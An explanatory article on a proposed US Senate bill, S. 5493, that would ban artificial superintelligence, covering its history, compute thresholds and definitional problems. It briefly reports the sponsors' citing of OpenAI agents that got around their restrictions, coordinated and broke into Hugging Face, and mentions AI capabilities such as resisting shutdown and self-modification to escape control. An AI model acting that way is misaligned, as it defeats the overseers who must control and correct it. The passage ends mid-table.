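# The Proposed US Ban on Artificial Superintelligence: Scope, Penalties and the Problem of Definition

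## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and how it came about

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) is a bill in the United States Congress that would make it a federal crime to build artificial superintelligence, or an AI system with any one of six traits that its sponsors regard as warning signs. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. Congress has not enacted it.

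Superintelligence generally means a still theoretical AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky fear it because an AI that improves itself could quickly become too capable for humans to oversee. If its goals differed from ours, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

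The bill has five main parts. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence and on any system that displays a "precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the ban covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even if it never leaves the company. The second part is a temporary pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter, a kind of federal permission, to build or sell advanced AI. The third part creates the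 department, a cabinet-level agency with a board of scientific advisers. It would examine developers' plans before they start and decide whether a finished system may be released to the public. The fourth part sets penalties of up to twenty years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. The fifth directs the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere.

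### The data center moratorium of March 2026

Six months earlier, Sanders had tried to slow AI by targeting data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run their models. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S. 4214, would have halted construction of new data centers and upgrades of existing ones "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" from the dangers of AI. It would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without protective laws of their own. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill with Sanders, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that she would introduce a companion bill in the House.

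That bill's findings, which the sponsors set out in *Section by Section* (2026), began with warnings from AI industry leaders. They quoted Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of more immediate harms: surveillance by immigration authorities, sexually explicit deepfakes, and higher electric bills for people who live near the sites. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* described the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to write strong federal rules before the industry grew further.

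A halt on construction is relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector can see a building site and nobody has to judge how capable a machine is before ordering work to stop. But it prevents dangerous AI only indirectly, since a company could keep training stronger models on the computers it already owned. The September bill targets the models themselves. Casar has stressed that it would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken warmly of the medical breakthroughs the technology could bring. This narrower aim requires the law to define which systems are dangerous, and whether someone goes to prison may depend on that definition.

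### From announcement to introduction

Sanders and Casar announced the new bill on 3 September 2026 with a press release and a one-page summary, nearly three weeks before they had a text to introduce. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which according to Common Dreams would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

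*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill introduced later, as Stan reported it, instead requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which excludes a machine that only equals people. Only the introduced text could become law, so comments from early September may address a definition that the sponsors have since changed.

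The sponsors introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September, the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They gave the text first to the Associated Press, whose report appeared as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders had prepared for the introduction the week before by hosting a briefing with experts for colleagues and speaking at an AI conference that also drew Republicans, including former White House adviser Steve Bannon.

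### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors' main argument is that AI companies admit they are losing control of their products but keep building stronger ones. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cited as its main evidence a July 2026 episode in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and coordinated with one another. The episode included a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The sponsors also said that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, which they took as a sign that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In a call with reporters on the day the bill was introduced, Sanders warned of a possible catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and of dangers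 to democratic institutions and the financial system.

Sanders and Casar also presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their earlier promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI made similar statements in 2025. The sponsors said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

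This part of the argument supports the pause much better than the ban. Each company promised to stop if its safeguards fell short, and the company itself would judge whether they had. A pause that lifts once a regulator has rules in place is also conditional, but the regulator makes the judgment instead of the company. The permanent ban would keep superintelligence illegal however good the safeguards were, and none of the companies promised to stop on those terms.

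Casar also argued against relying on voluntary commitments, telling reporters that letting firms act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is broadly true of the industries most people would think of. A drug company does not decide alone that its drug is safe enough to sell, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate before its planes carry passengers. But these are examples of licensing, which makes them good precedents for a charter and weaker ones for a permanent prohibition. For the prohibition, the sponsors drew a comparison with the unlawful development of nuclear weapons. Whether that comparison is apt depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is.

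### Who supports the bill and who does not

Some current employees of the companies that the bill would restrain support it, as do outside experts, according to a statement that the Associated Press obtained. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, wrote that superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe for humanity the most likely outcome of the present course. Scholz thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", while the bill would make it permanent.

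These people were speaking for themselves, as Scholz said expressly, and their statements do not commit their employers. The statements are good evidence that some insiders who understand the technology fear superintelligence, but little evidence of how common that view is among the thousands of people who work at these companies. The heads of several laboratories, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, have called for more government oversight of AI, which is very different from endorsing this bill. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

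That objection is also central to the case against the bill. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank for science and technology policy, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement issued on the day of the announcement (ITIF, 2026). Castro argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families, while many of the gravest risks "remain speculative". He said safety research should continue alongside the development of stronger systems, and that Congress should fund more of it. He also argued that China would carry on regardless, so the United States would lose its lead and the risks would remain.

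Castro was responding to the announcement, before the bill's text existed, so he was objecting to the idea of a ban and not to its drafting. The two sides are partly arguing about different things when they discuss benefits, because the bill would leave weaker systems alone and the sponsors want the medical advances too. The question of China is harder. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, it is dangerous wherever it is built, and an American ban would stop only American builders. The sponsors address this in the foreign policy part of the bill, and Sanders has urged President Donald Trump to work with Xi on limits that include a ban. But the domestic ban would take effect even without a treaty. Readers who think American restraint makes an agreement with China more likely will find this reasonable, while those who expect Beijing to use the time to catch up will side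 with Castro.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares much of the sponsors' worry, also did not back the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that the problem needed "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal, which would put the international agreement first.

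The Trump administration rejects the Act's premise. On 22 September, the day before the bill's introduction, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration had also helped to write the opposite approach into the Carolina Principles, which all the members of the G20 endorsed at the start of September at a meeting co-hosted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Forkast reported that the principles advise governments against creating regulatory bodies specifically for AI. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would be one.

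### Status in December 2026

A bill becomes law if the House and Senate pass it in the same form and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills fail long before then. A bill usually goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing, and in the 119th Congress the chairs are Republicans. The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" on the day it appeared, noting that this Congress had struggled to agree even on much less sweeping AI rules. By early December 2026, no committee hearing, vote, list of cosponsors or numbered House companion had come to light.

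Time is now the larger obstacle. Any bill that a Congress has not enacted by the end of its two-year term expires, and the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The elections of 3 November cannot help S. 5493, because the new Congress takes office only after the bill has expired. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it under a new number and start the process again.

Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress want the ban to be a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for lawmakers. Even a bill that cannot pass gives a candidate something definite to endorse. Later bills may also reuse its wording. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it.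 Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the text of S. 5493.

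## How the bill defines artificial intelligence and advanced AI

In S. 5493, the definition of "artificial intelligence" determines which software the bill concerns, and the definition of "advanced AI" determines which systems developers would have to stop building until a regulator had rules in place.

### Artificial intelligence

The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar uses the term "artificial intelligence" without defining it, and press coverage of the introduced text has concentrated on superintelligence. Congress already has a general definition in section 9401 of title 15 of the United States Code, a section it wrote to coordinate federal AI research. Later bills and executive orders have often borrowed that definition, and the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) cites it in a memo explaining AI to state legislators. S. 5493 may use this very broad definition or one of its own,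 but section 9401 is the natural point of comparison.

The bill defines AI as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Such systems take in information from machines and people, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to produce options. The definition sets no minimum size, skill or danger.

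A spam filter easily meets the definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It learns which words and senders to suspect from messages that users have marked as junk, then decides where each new message goes. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also qualifies, since it predicts text and can recommend or carry out actions. An AI that pursues goals of its own probably still qualifies if it is able to work towards "human-defined objectives", because the definition requires only that a system "can" do so.

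Some chess engines fit the definition more clearly than others. Most of the strongest ones today score positions with a neural network trained on an enormous number of examples, and they fit it well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched millions of positions a second and scored them largely by rules its engineers had written. It is debatable whether that amounts to building a model "through analysis in an automated manner", as section 9401 requires. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act exclude chess programs that search moves and score them by fixed rules from the European definition, because such programs do not learn from data.

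The spreadsheet is the most awkward case because section 9401, read literally, covers it. Suppose a shop manager enters three years of monthly sales, and the program fits a straight line to them and projects the next quarter. The manager has set the objective, and the program has made a prediction that will influence how much stock the shop orders. Fitting the line is an automated analysis that produces a model. The Commission's guidelines exclude very simple forecasting, but the American statute has no such exception, so a judge who thought the result absurd would have to read one into it.

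This breadth does little harm in a law about research funding. It would be alarming in a criminal law if the penalties applied to AI as such, but S. 5493 applies them to narrower categories: superintelligence, precursor characteristics and advanced AI. The spam filter stays legal because it can't do anything on the bill's list of warning signs. The line between lawful and criminal software therefore depends almost entirely on the narrower terms, so any vagueness in them matters more than it would if the bill defined AI tightly.

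The choice of base definition matters most for small, specialised programs. The computing threshold applies only to the pause, and Reason mentions no minimum size in its account of the ban on precursor characteristics. The North Dakota memo classes speech recognition, customer service agents and image analysis as "narrow" AI, meaning AI trained for specific tasks. A base definition that left out narrow AI would exempt such tools from the ban. Under a definition like the one in section 9401, the bill would cover a narrow program for designing molecules if it could help someone design a chemical weapon, because the capacity to "uplift" such design is one of the six traits, according to Roll Call. The sponsors may well want that result, though it differs greatly from the popular picture of a ban on machines cleverer than people.

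### The 10^25 threshold

The bill defines advanced AI differently, using a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform while training a model. Stan took the figure from the sponsors' section-by-section summary of the bill.

Developers rarely count these operations one by one. For language models they use the estimate

C = 6ND

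where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words on which it trains). The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and this costs about twice as much, or 4N. The total is 6N for each token and 6ND for all of them.

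A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of a model that Meta released in 2024, comes out at

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is about two thirds of the way to the threshold, so the pause would not touch it. Meta's largest model of that year, Llama 3.1 405B, had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

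That is nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would also have crossed it if Meta had continued training it to about 24 trillion tokens. A company that wants to stay below the threshold can therefore plan from the start to use a smaller model, less data or both.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the estimate should count only the active ones, because idle parameters add no computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 with the active count, well under the threshold, but about 6 × 10^25 with the full count. An official who used the full count would wrongly conclude that the model was well over the threshold.

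An inspector can check a developer's declared compute against its hardware. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used for training, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand of these chips would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If a company's electricity bills and chip rentals imply ten times the compute it declared, the declaration is wrong.

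### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, had identified more than thirty models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The total is certainly higher now. Some newer models are far above the threshold, such as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI put at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, or fifty times the threshold. Many of these figures are estimates because leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the parameter and token counts that the formula needs, though a regulator with the power to demand those counts would not have this difficulty.

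The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold but imposes much milder rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can continue training and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It requires developers above that threshold to publish information about their safety practices and report critical incidents, with more extensive duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

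The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a rival Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley introduced with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, the bill also uses the higher threshold, defining an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would let the energy secretary replace that definition with a rule that Congress approves.

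Llama 3.1 405B would thus count as advanced under S. 5493 and fall within the European presumption, but neither SB 53 nor S. 2938 would cover it. S. 5493 combines the lower threshold with by far the heaviest consequences. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, the prison terms apply to people who violate or circumvent "the pauses and prohibitions", so building a model above the threshold during the pause could be a crime even if the model had no dangerous traits.

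A low threshold makes sense if the purpose of the pause is to stop companies from approaching superintelligence before the rules are written. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have left considerable room for stronger models. However, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of eight in two years, so a developer could then match Llama 3.1 405B with about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. A fixed threshold would gradually allow systems as capable as those it once blocked. This is a good reason to include a power to adjust it, like the one in S. 2938, although lowering the threshold would also bring in more small developers.

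### Which operations count

The formula covers the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further, and they build new models from existing ones. Stan reports the sponsors' definition as "trained on 10^25 or more operations", which leaves unclear how to count the operations in this later work.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest to classify. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and updates to the model make the successful kinds more likely. This is training in the ordinary sense, so its operations should count. It is less clear whether generating the attempts counts too, since a model also produces text after release. If it does, each token that the model both writes and trains on takes about 8N operations, 2N to write it and 6N to learn from it. The 70-billion-parameter model above is 3.7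 × 10^24 operations below the threshold, so it would reach the threshold after about 6.6 trillion such tokens.

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a small amount of extra training, which raises the question of whose operations count. If a hospital downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it on a billion tokens of medical text, it performs about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than one ten-thousandth of what Meta performed. If all the operations in the model's history count, the hospital is developing advanced AI and must stop until the pause ends. Counting only the hospital's own operations would leave it far below the threshold, but would do the same for a well-funded company that takes somebody else's model and makes it much more dangerous.

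Other laws address this more explicitly. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's AI Act counts compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The European Commission's guidelines add that someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Under that rule, the hospital would not take on those duties.

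Distillation is a way of training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes only about 4.8 × 10^22 operations. If a 405-billion-parameter teacher generated all those tokens, that took another 8.1 × 10^23, and the total is still below a tenth of the threshold. A regulator could put the student above the threshold only by also counting the teacher's own training. That would be a strange result for a model that may run on a laptop, but if regulators ignore the teacher entirely, developers could turn an advanced system into many small ones that inherit some of its abilities and escape the pause.

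Merging models can cause double counting. Developers can merge two models built from the same base by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. If two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model each have a history of 6.3 × 10^24 operations, adding the histories gives 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but most of that sum is the same training run counted twice. Products that pass each question to one of several separate models raise a similar counting problem. The bill, as reported, applies the threshold to "systems", and it is unclear whether a system made of five models that are each below the threshold would exceed it as a whole.

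A drafter could resolve most of these cases sensibly in a sentence or two. Those sentences matter in this bill because they could decide whether someone has committed a crime. In California or Europe, a wrong guess about what the law covers would more likely lead to a fine and a correction.

### From the pause to the charter

Because the pause would start at once, a company halfway through a training run above the threshold would have to stop. It is less clear what would happen to models already on the market. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a pause on development, so people could presumably keep using existing chatbots. But companies continually retrain the models they have released, and updating a model above the threshold might count as development. In his office's September announcement, Sanders spoke of pausing "increasingly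 powerful AI", which suggests that the sponsors are thinking of new and stronger models rather than repairs to old ones.

The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set its rules. The one-page summary had required only a regulator that was "up and running", with rules and a process for reviewing models. Taken literally, full staffing is a stricter condition, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Someone would have to decide how many are acceptable.

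Congress has created departments quickly before. President George W. Bush signed the law establishing the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department took over most of its component agencies the following March. But those agencies already had employees and rules. A department for AI would have to compete for specialists with some of the richest companies in the world and write its rules from scratch. Federal agencies normally write rules by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments, considering them and issuing a final version. For a complicated subject, this often takes more than a year, and companies can then challenge the rules in court.

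The reported conditions include no date on which the pause would end automatically, so its length would depend on whoever runs and funds the department. Opponents of a new agency have sometimes tried to weaken it by leaving it without a leader. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, Republican senators blocked a vote on a director while they demanded changes to its structure, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. Under S. 5493, the same tactic would prolong the pause. AI companies would have strong reason to want the department staffed quickly, and anyone who preferred a permanent halt could get one in practice by keeping it understaffed. The sponsors call the pause temporary, and they probably mean it, but a deadline or fallback rules would make that much more convincing.

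Once the pause ended, the charter system would replace it. The system would resemble the one for national banks, which need a federal charter before they can open and remain under supervision afterwards. A charter would cover only the company, so the department would still have to review the plan for each new system and approve the finished system before release.

The department would also oversee systems between the plan and the release. According to the one-page summary, it would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. If a developer had built superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. The department could not license superintelligence, because the ban is permanent and a charter gives no exemption from it.

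This sequence may leave a gap for use inside the company. Cappelletti writes that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, but Roll Call specifies public deployment. If Roll Call's wording reflects the bill, a chartered company could finish a model and use it for its own research before the department had approved it. The ban on precursor characteristics would partly close this gap, since it also covers systems that never leave the company. But it would apply only to models with one of the listed traits, and the purpose of the review might be to find out whether a model has any of them.

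### Measuring before training and judging afterwards

The pause and the ban also differ in when a developer can know that it is about to break the law. An engineer can use 6ND to estimate training compute before the company rents any chips, and can stop a run before it reaches the threshold. No comparable calculation predicts what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as compute grows, but particular skills are much harder to forecast. Developers discover many of these skills by testing the model after training, and users sometimes find others months later.

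A chartered company could get permission for a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, train the model exactly as planned, and then find in tests that it can automate AI research, which Reason reports as the first precursor characteristic in the bill. The company would then possess a system that the ban forbids anyone to possess, despite having followed every step of the licensing process. Supervised removal of the dangerous capabilities might bring it back into compliance, and a careful department would want companies to report such discoveries promptly. But the one-page summary mentions no protection from prosecution for companies that do, and without it their lawyers might prefer that nobody ran the tests.

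## Superintelligence defined by comparison with human ability

Developers would need to know which evaluation results make a model illegal to keep. The bill permanently bans any system that meets either of its two tests for superintelligence. The human-comparison test covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance widely enough, and the disempowerment test covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The human-comparison test is harder to apply than it sounds, because the result depends heavily on which humans and which abilities the examiner picks.

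### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar included systems that merely match human ability, while the introduced text requires a system to exceed it. Cappelletti and Roll Call agree with Stan on that change, but only Stan gives a measure of breadth, "most domains or tasks", which is somewhat more exact than the summary's "broad range".

The September wording covers AGI, because a system that merely equals people across many tasks would meet it. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, a Senate defence bill of July 2025 defines AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and would set up a committee to study what AGI might mean for national defence. The September wording would have criminalised almost the same thing under the name superintelligence.

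The sponsors may never have meant to cover systems that only match human intelligence. On the day they published the summary, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". The introduced text may simply correct a mistake in the summary.

The correction narrows the bill, though perhaps by less than it seems, because AI abilities are uneven. A system that equals people on average will usually be better than them in some domains and worse in others. Suppose it is better in five domains out of ten. It is a fair example of AGI, and the human-comparison test does not classify it as superintelligence. If an update then makes it better in a sixth domain, it exceeds people in most domains, and the company possesses artificial superintelligence under that test.

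Some definitions of AGI already go that far. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is very close to the test in the introduced bill. Axios reported that Greg Brockman said OpenAI's Astra model might qualify as AGI. If he was using the charter's definition, he was describing a system that might also be superintelligence under the bill.

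### How other definitions set the bar

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good chose such a demanding standard because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human designer could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not meet that standard, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

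Recent campaigners have kept the threshold for superintelligence high. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement in October 2025 about AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

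S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, sets a lower performance threshold but adds other conditions. It defines superintelligence as a system that can work unsupervised for a long time in open-ended settings, does at least as well as people in most areas of thinking, and has the potential to alter itself to escape human control. The definition joins these traits with "and", so a system needs all three. A program that outperformed people in most fields but only answered questions would not qualify. Under S. 5493, the comparison with humans is enough by itself, and a system's ability to modify its own functions is a separate ground for prohibition.

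| Definition | Size of the lead | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Far surpasses any person | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom (2014) | Greatly exceeds humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Matches or exceeds humans | Most domains, with two further traits |
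| Summary of 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| S. 5493, as Stan reports it | Exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks |

The definitions by Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute all require a large lead over people in nearly everything. S. 5493, as reported, requires a lead only in "most" domains, and has no word like "far" or "greatly" to say how large it must be. A system that did one per cent better than people in 51 per cent of domains would be superintelligence under the bill but not under the older definitions.

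A reasonable argument for the lower bar is that a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything might be impossible to switch off, so a law that covered only such machines could come too late. But the lower bar adds less protection in this bill than it would on its own, because the pause and the ban on precursor characteristics already apply earlier.

The definitions also have different consequences. The Future of Life Institute's statement, quoted in *Superintelligence ban*, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work is safe and "strong public buy-in". S. 5493 would permanently ban a wider class of systems. In the Senate text of S. 2938, the definition mainly determines what the Department of Energy would study. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and would propose forms of oversight, possibly including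 nationalisation. Developers who stayed out of the testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not make building superintelligence a crime, so a slightly loose definition would probably lead, at worst, to a poorly targeted report.

### Which humans

"Human cognitive performance" could mean that of the median adult, a competent professional in each field, the best person alive in each field, or many people working together.

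The median adult is the easiest of these standards to surpass. Most adults cannot read an X-ray, write a computer program or hold a conversation in Japanese, so a machine needs only modest skill to outperform them in most professional fields. Under this standard, the ban would probably cover much of the AI already on the market.

The sponsors do not seem to have intended this. In the September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar warned of what might happen "if we allow Artificial Superintelligence to be built", which implies that nobody has built it yet. The bill also pauses advanced AI and later lets chartered companies build it. If beating the median adult in most fields were enough to make a system illegal, the department would have few advanced systems left to approve, and courts generally avoid reading one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless.

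Neither argument helps much in deciding whether to compare systems with professionals or with the best people alive, and the gap between those two is wide. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. The paper reserves the term artificial superintelligence for a general system that outperforms every human. A system better than nine professionals out of ten would be two grades short of superintelligence on this scale, but a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it exceeds human performance.

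The most lenient reading for developers would compare a system with people working together. No individual can design a jet engine or run a large drug trial alone, but companies and hospitals do both. Under this reading, a system could surpass every individual in every field and still be lawful. That seems far from what the sponsors want, although the word "human" alone does not rule out this reading.

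### Which abilities and how to count them

The word "cognitive" presumably excludes strength and dexterity, but many ordinary jobs mix thinking with physical work. A plumber looking for a leak behind a wall reasons about water pressure and the age of the pipes, then has to reach the right joint. An examiner could count the reasoning as a cognitive task and ignore the reaching, or treat the whole job as physical and exclude it.

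"Domains or tasks" can also be counted in two ways. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists roughly 19,000 tasks across occupations, but it covers only paid work. A system might outperform humans in most domains but not in most tasks, if the domains where it is weak contain the most tasks. Read literally, "or" would allow a prosecutor to use whichever count was worse for the defendant.

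A deeper problem is whether "performance" includes speed. A chatbot can write a mediocre essay in a few seconds, while a student needs an afternoon. The two are equal if only the quality of the essay counts, but the chatbot is far ahead if speed counts too. Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. AI is fast at almost every task it can do, so counting speed would bring AGI under a ban that the word "exceeds" seemed to exclude it from.

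Examiners would also have to decide how reliable a system must be. Suppose a machine gets each step of a job right 97 per cent of the time and a careful worker 99.5 per cent. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the machine finishes a twenty-step job without a mistake about 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20) and the worker about 90 per cent (0.995^20). Most employers would therefore want the worker for the whole job, although the two look almost equal when tested on single steps.

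The comparison must also specify which tools the humans may use. Lawyers use case databases and accountants use spreadsheets, so testing them without these tools would not measure how well they do their jobs. But if they may use any tool, including the AI system being tested, hardly any system could exceed human performance, because the human could usually submit the system's own answer. A sensible examiner would allow ordinary professional tools and forbid advanced AI, but would need to reconsider every year or so which software counts as ordinary.

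### What "can easily be modified" adds

The September summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used a similar phrase in its definition of powerful models with dangerous uses. That definition applied even to models with safeguards against misuse. This was sound, because a model that refuses to use an ability still has it, and a user with the model's files can often remove the refusal.

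The phrase could reach much further than that. A developer can connect a model to a search engine or a program that runs code, let it work longer on each answer, or have several copies check one another's work. Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of those they could measure raised performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than one per cent of the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold for the pause, could perform on suitable tasks like one trained with 4 × 10^25.

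A company could therefore test its model, find that it trails professionals in most fields, and still possess superintelligence because someone could easily improve it. To rule this out, the company would have to try every easy modification, including ones that nobody had invented yet. It is also unclear whether "easily" means easily for the company's own engineers or for an ordinary customer. Stan describes the introduced text as requiring a system to beat human performance and does not mention modification, so the sponsors may have dropped the phrase. Dropping it would make the offence clearer, but a company might then escape the ban by leaving out one component that it could quickly add.

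### A system with ten scores

Suppose examiners test a system in ten domains: mathematics, programming, medicine, foreign languages, writing, persuasion, law, teaching, long-term planning and visual perception. It beats the median adult in all but visual perception, competent professionals in the first six, and the best human in mathematics, programming and foreign languages. "Most" means at least six of the ten domains, and nine is a fair reading of Bostrom's "virtually all".

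| Comparison | Domains in which the system is ahead | If the law requires "most" | If the law requires "virtually all" |
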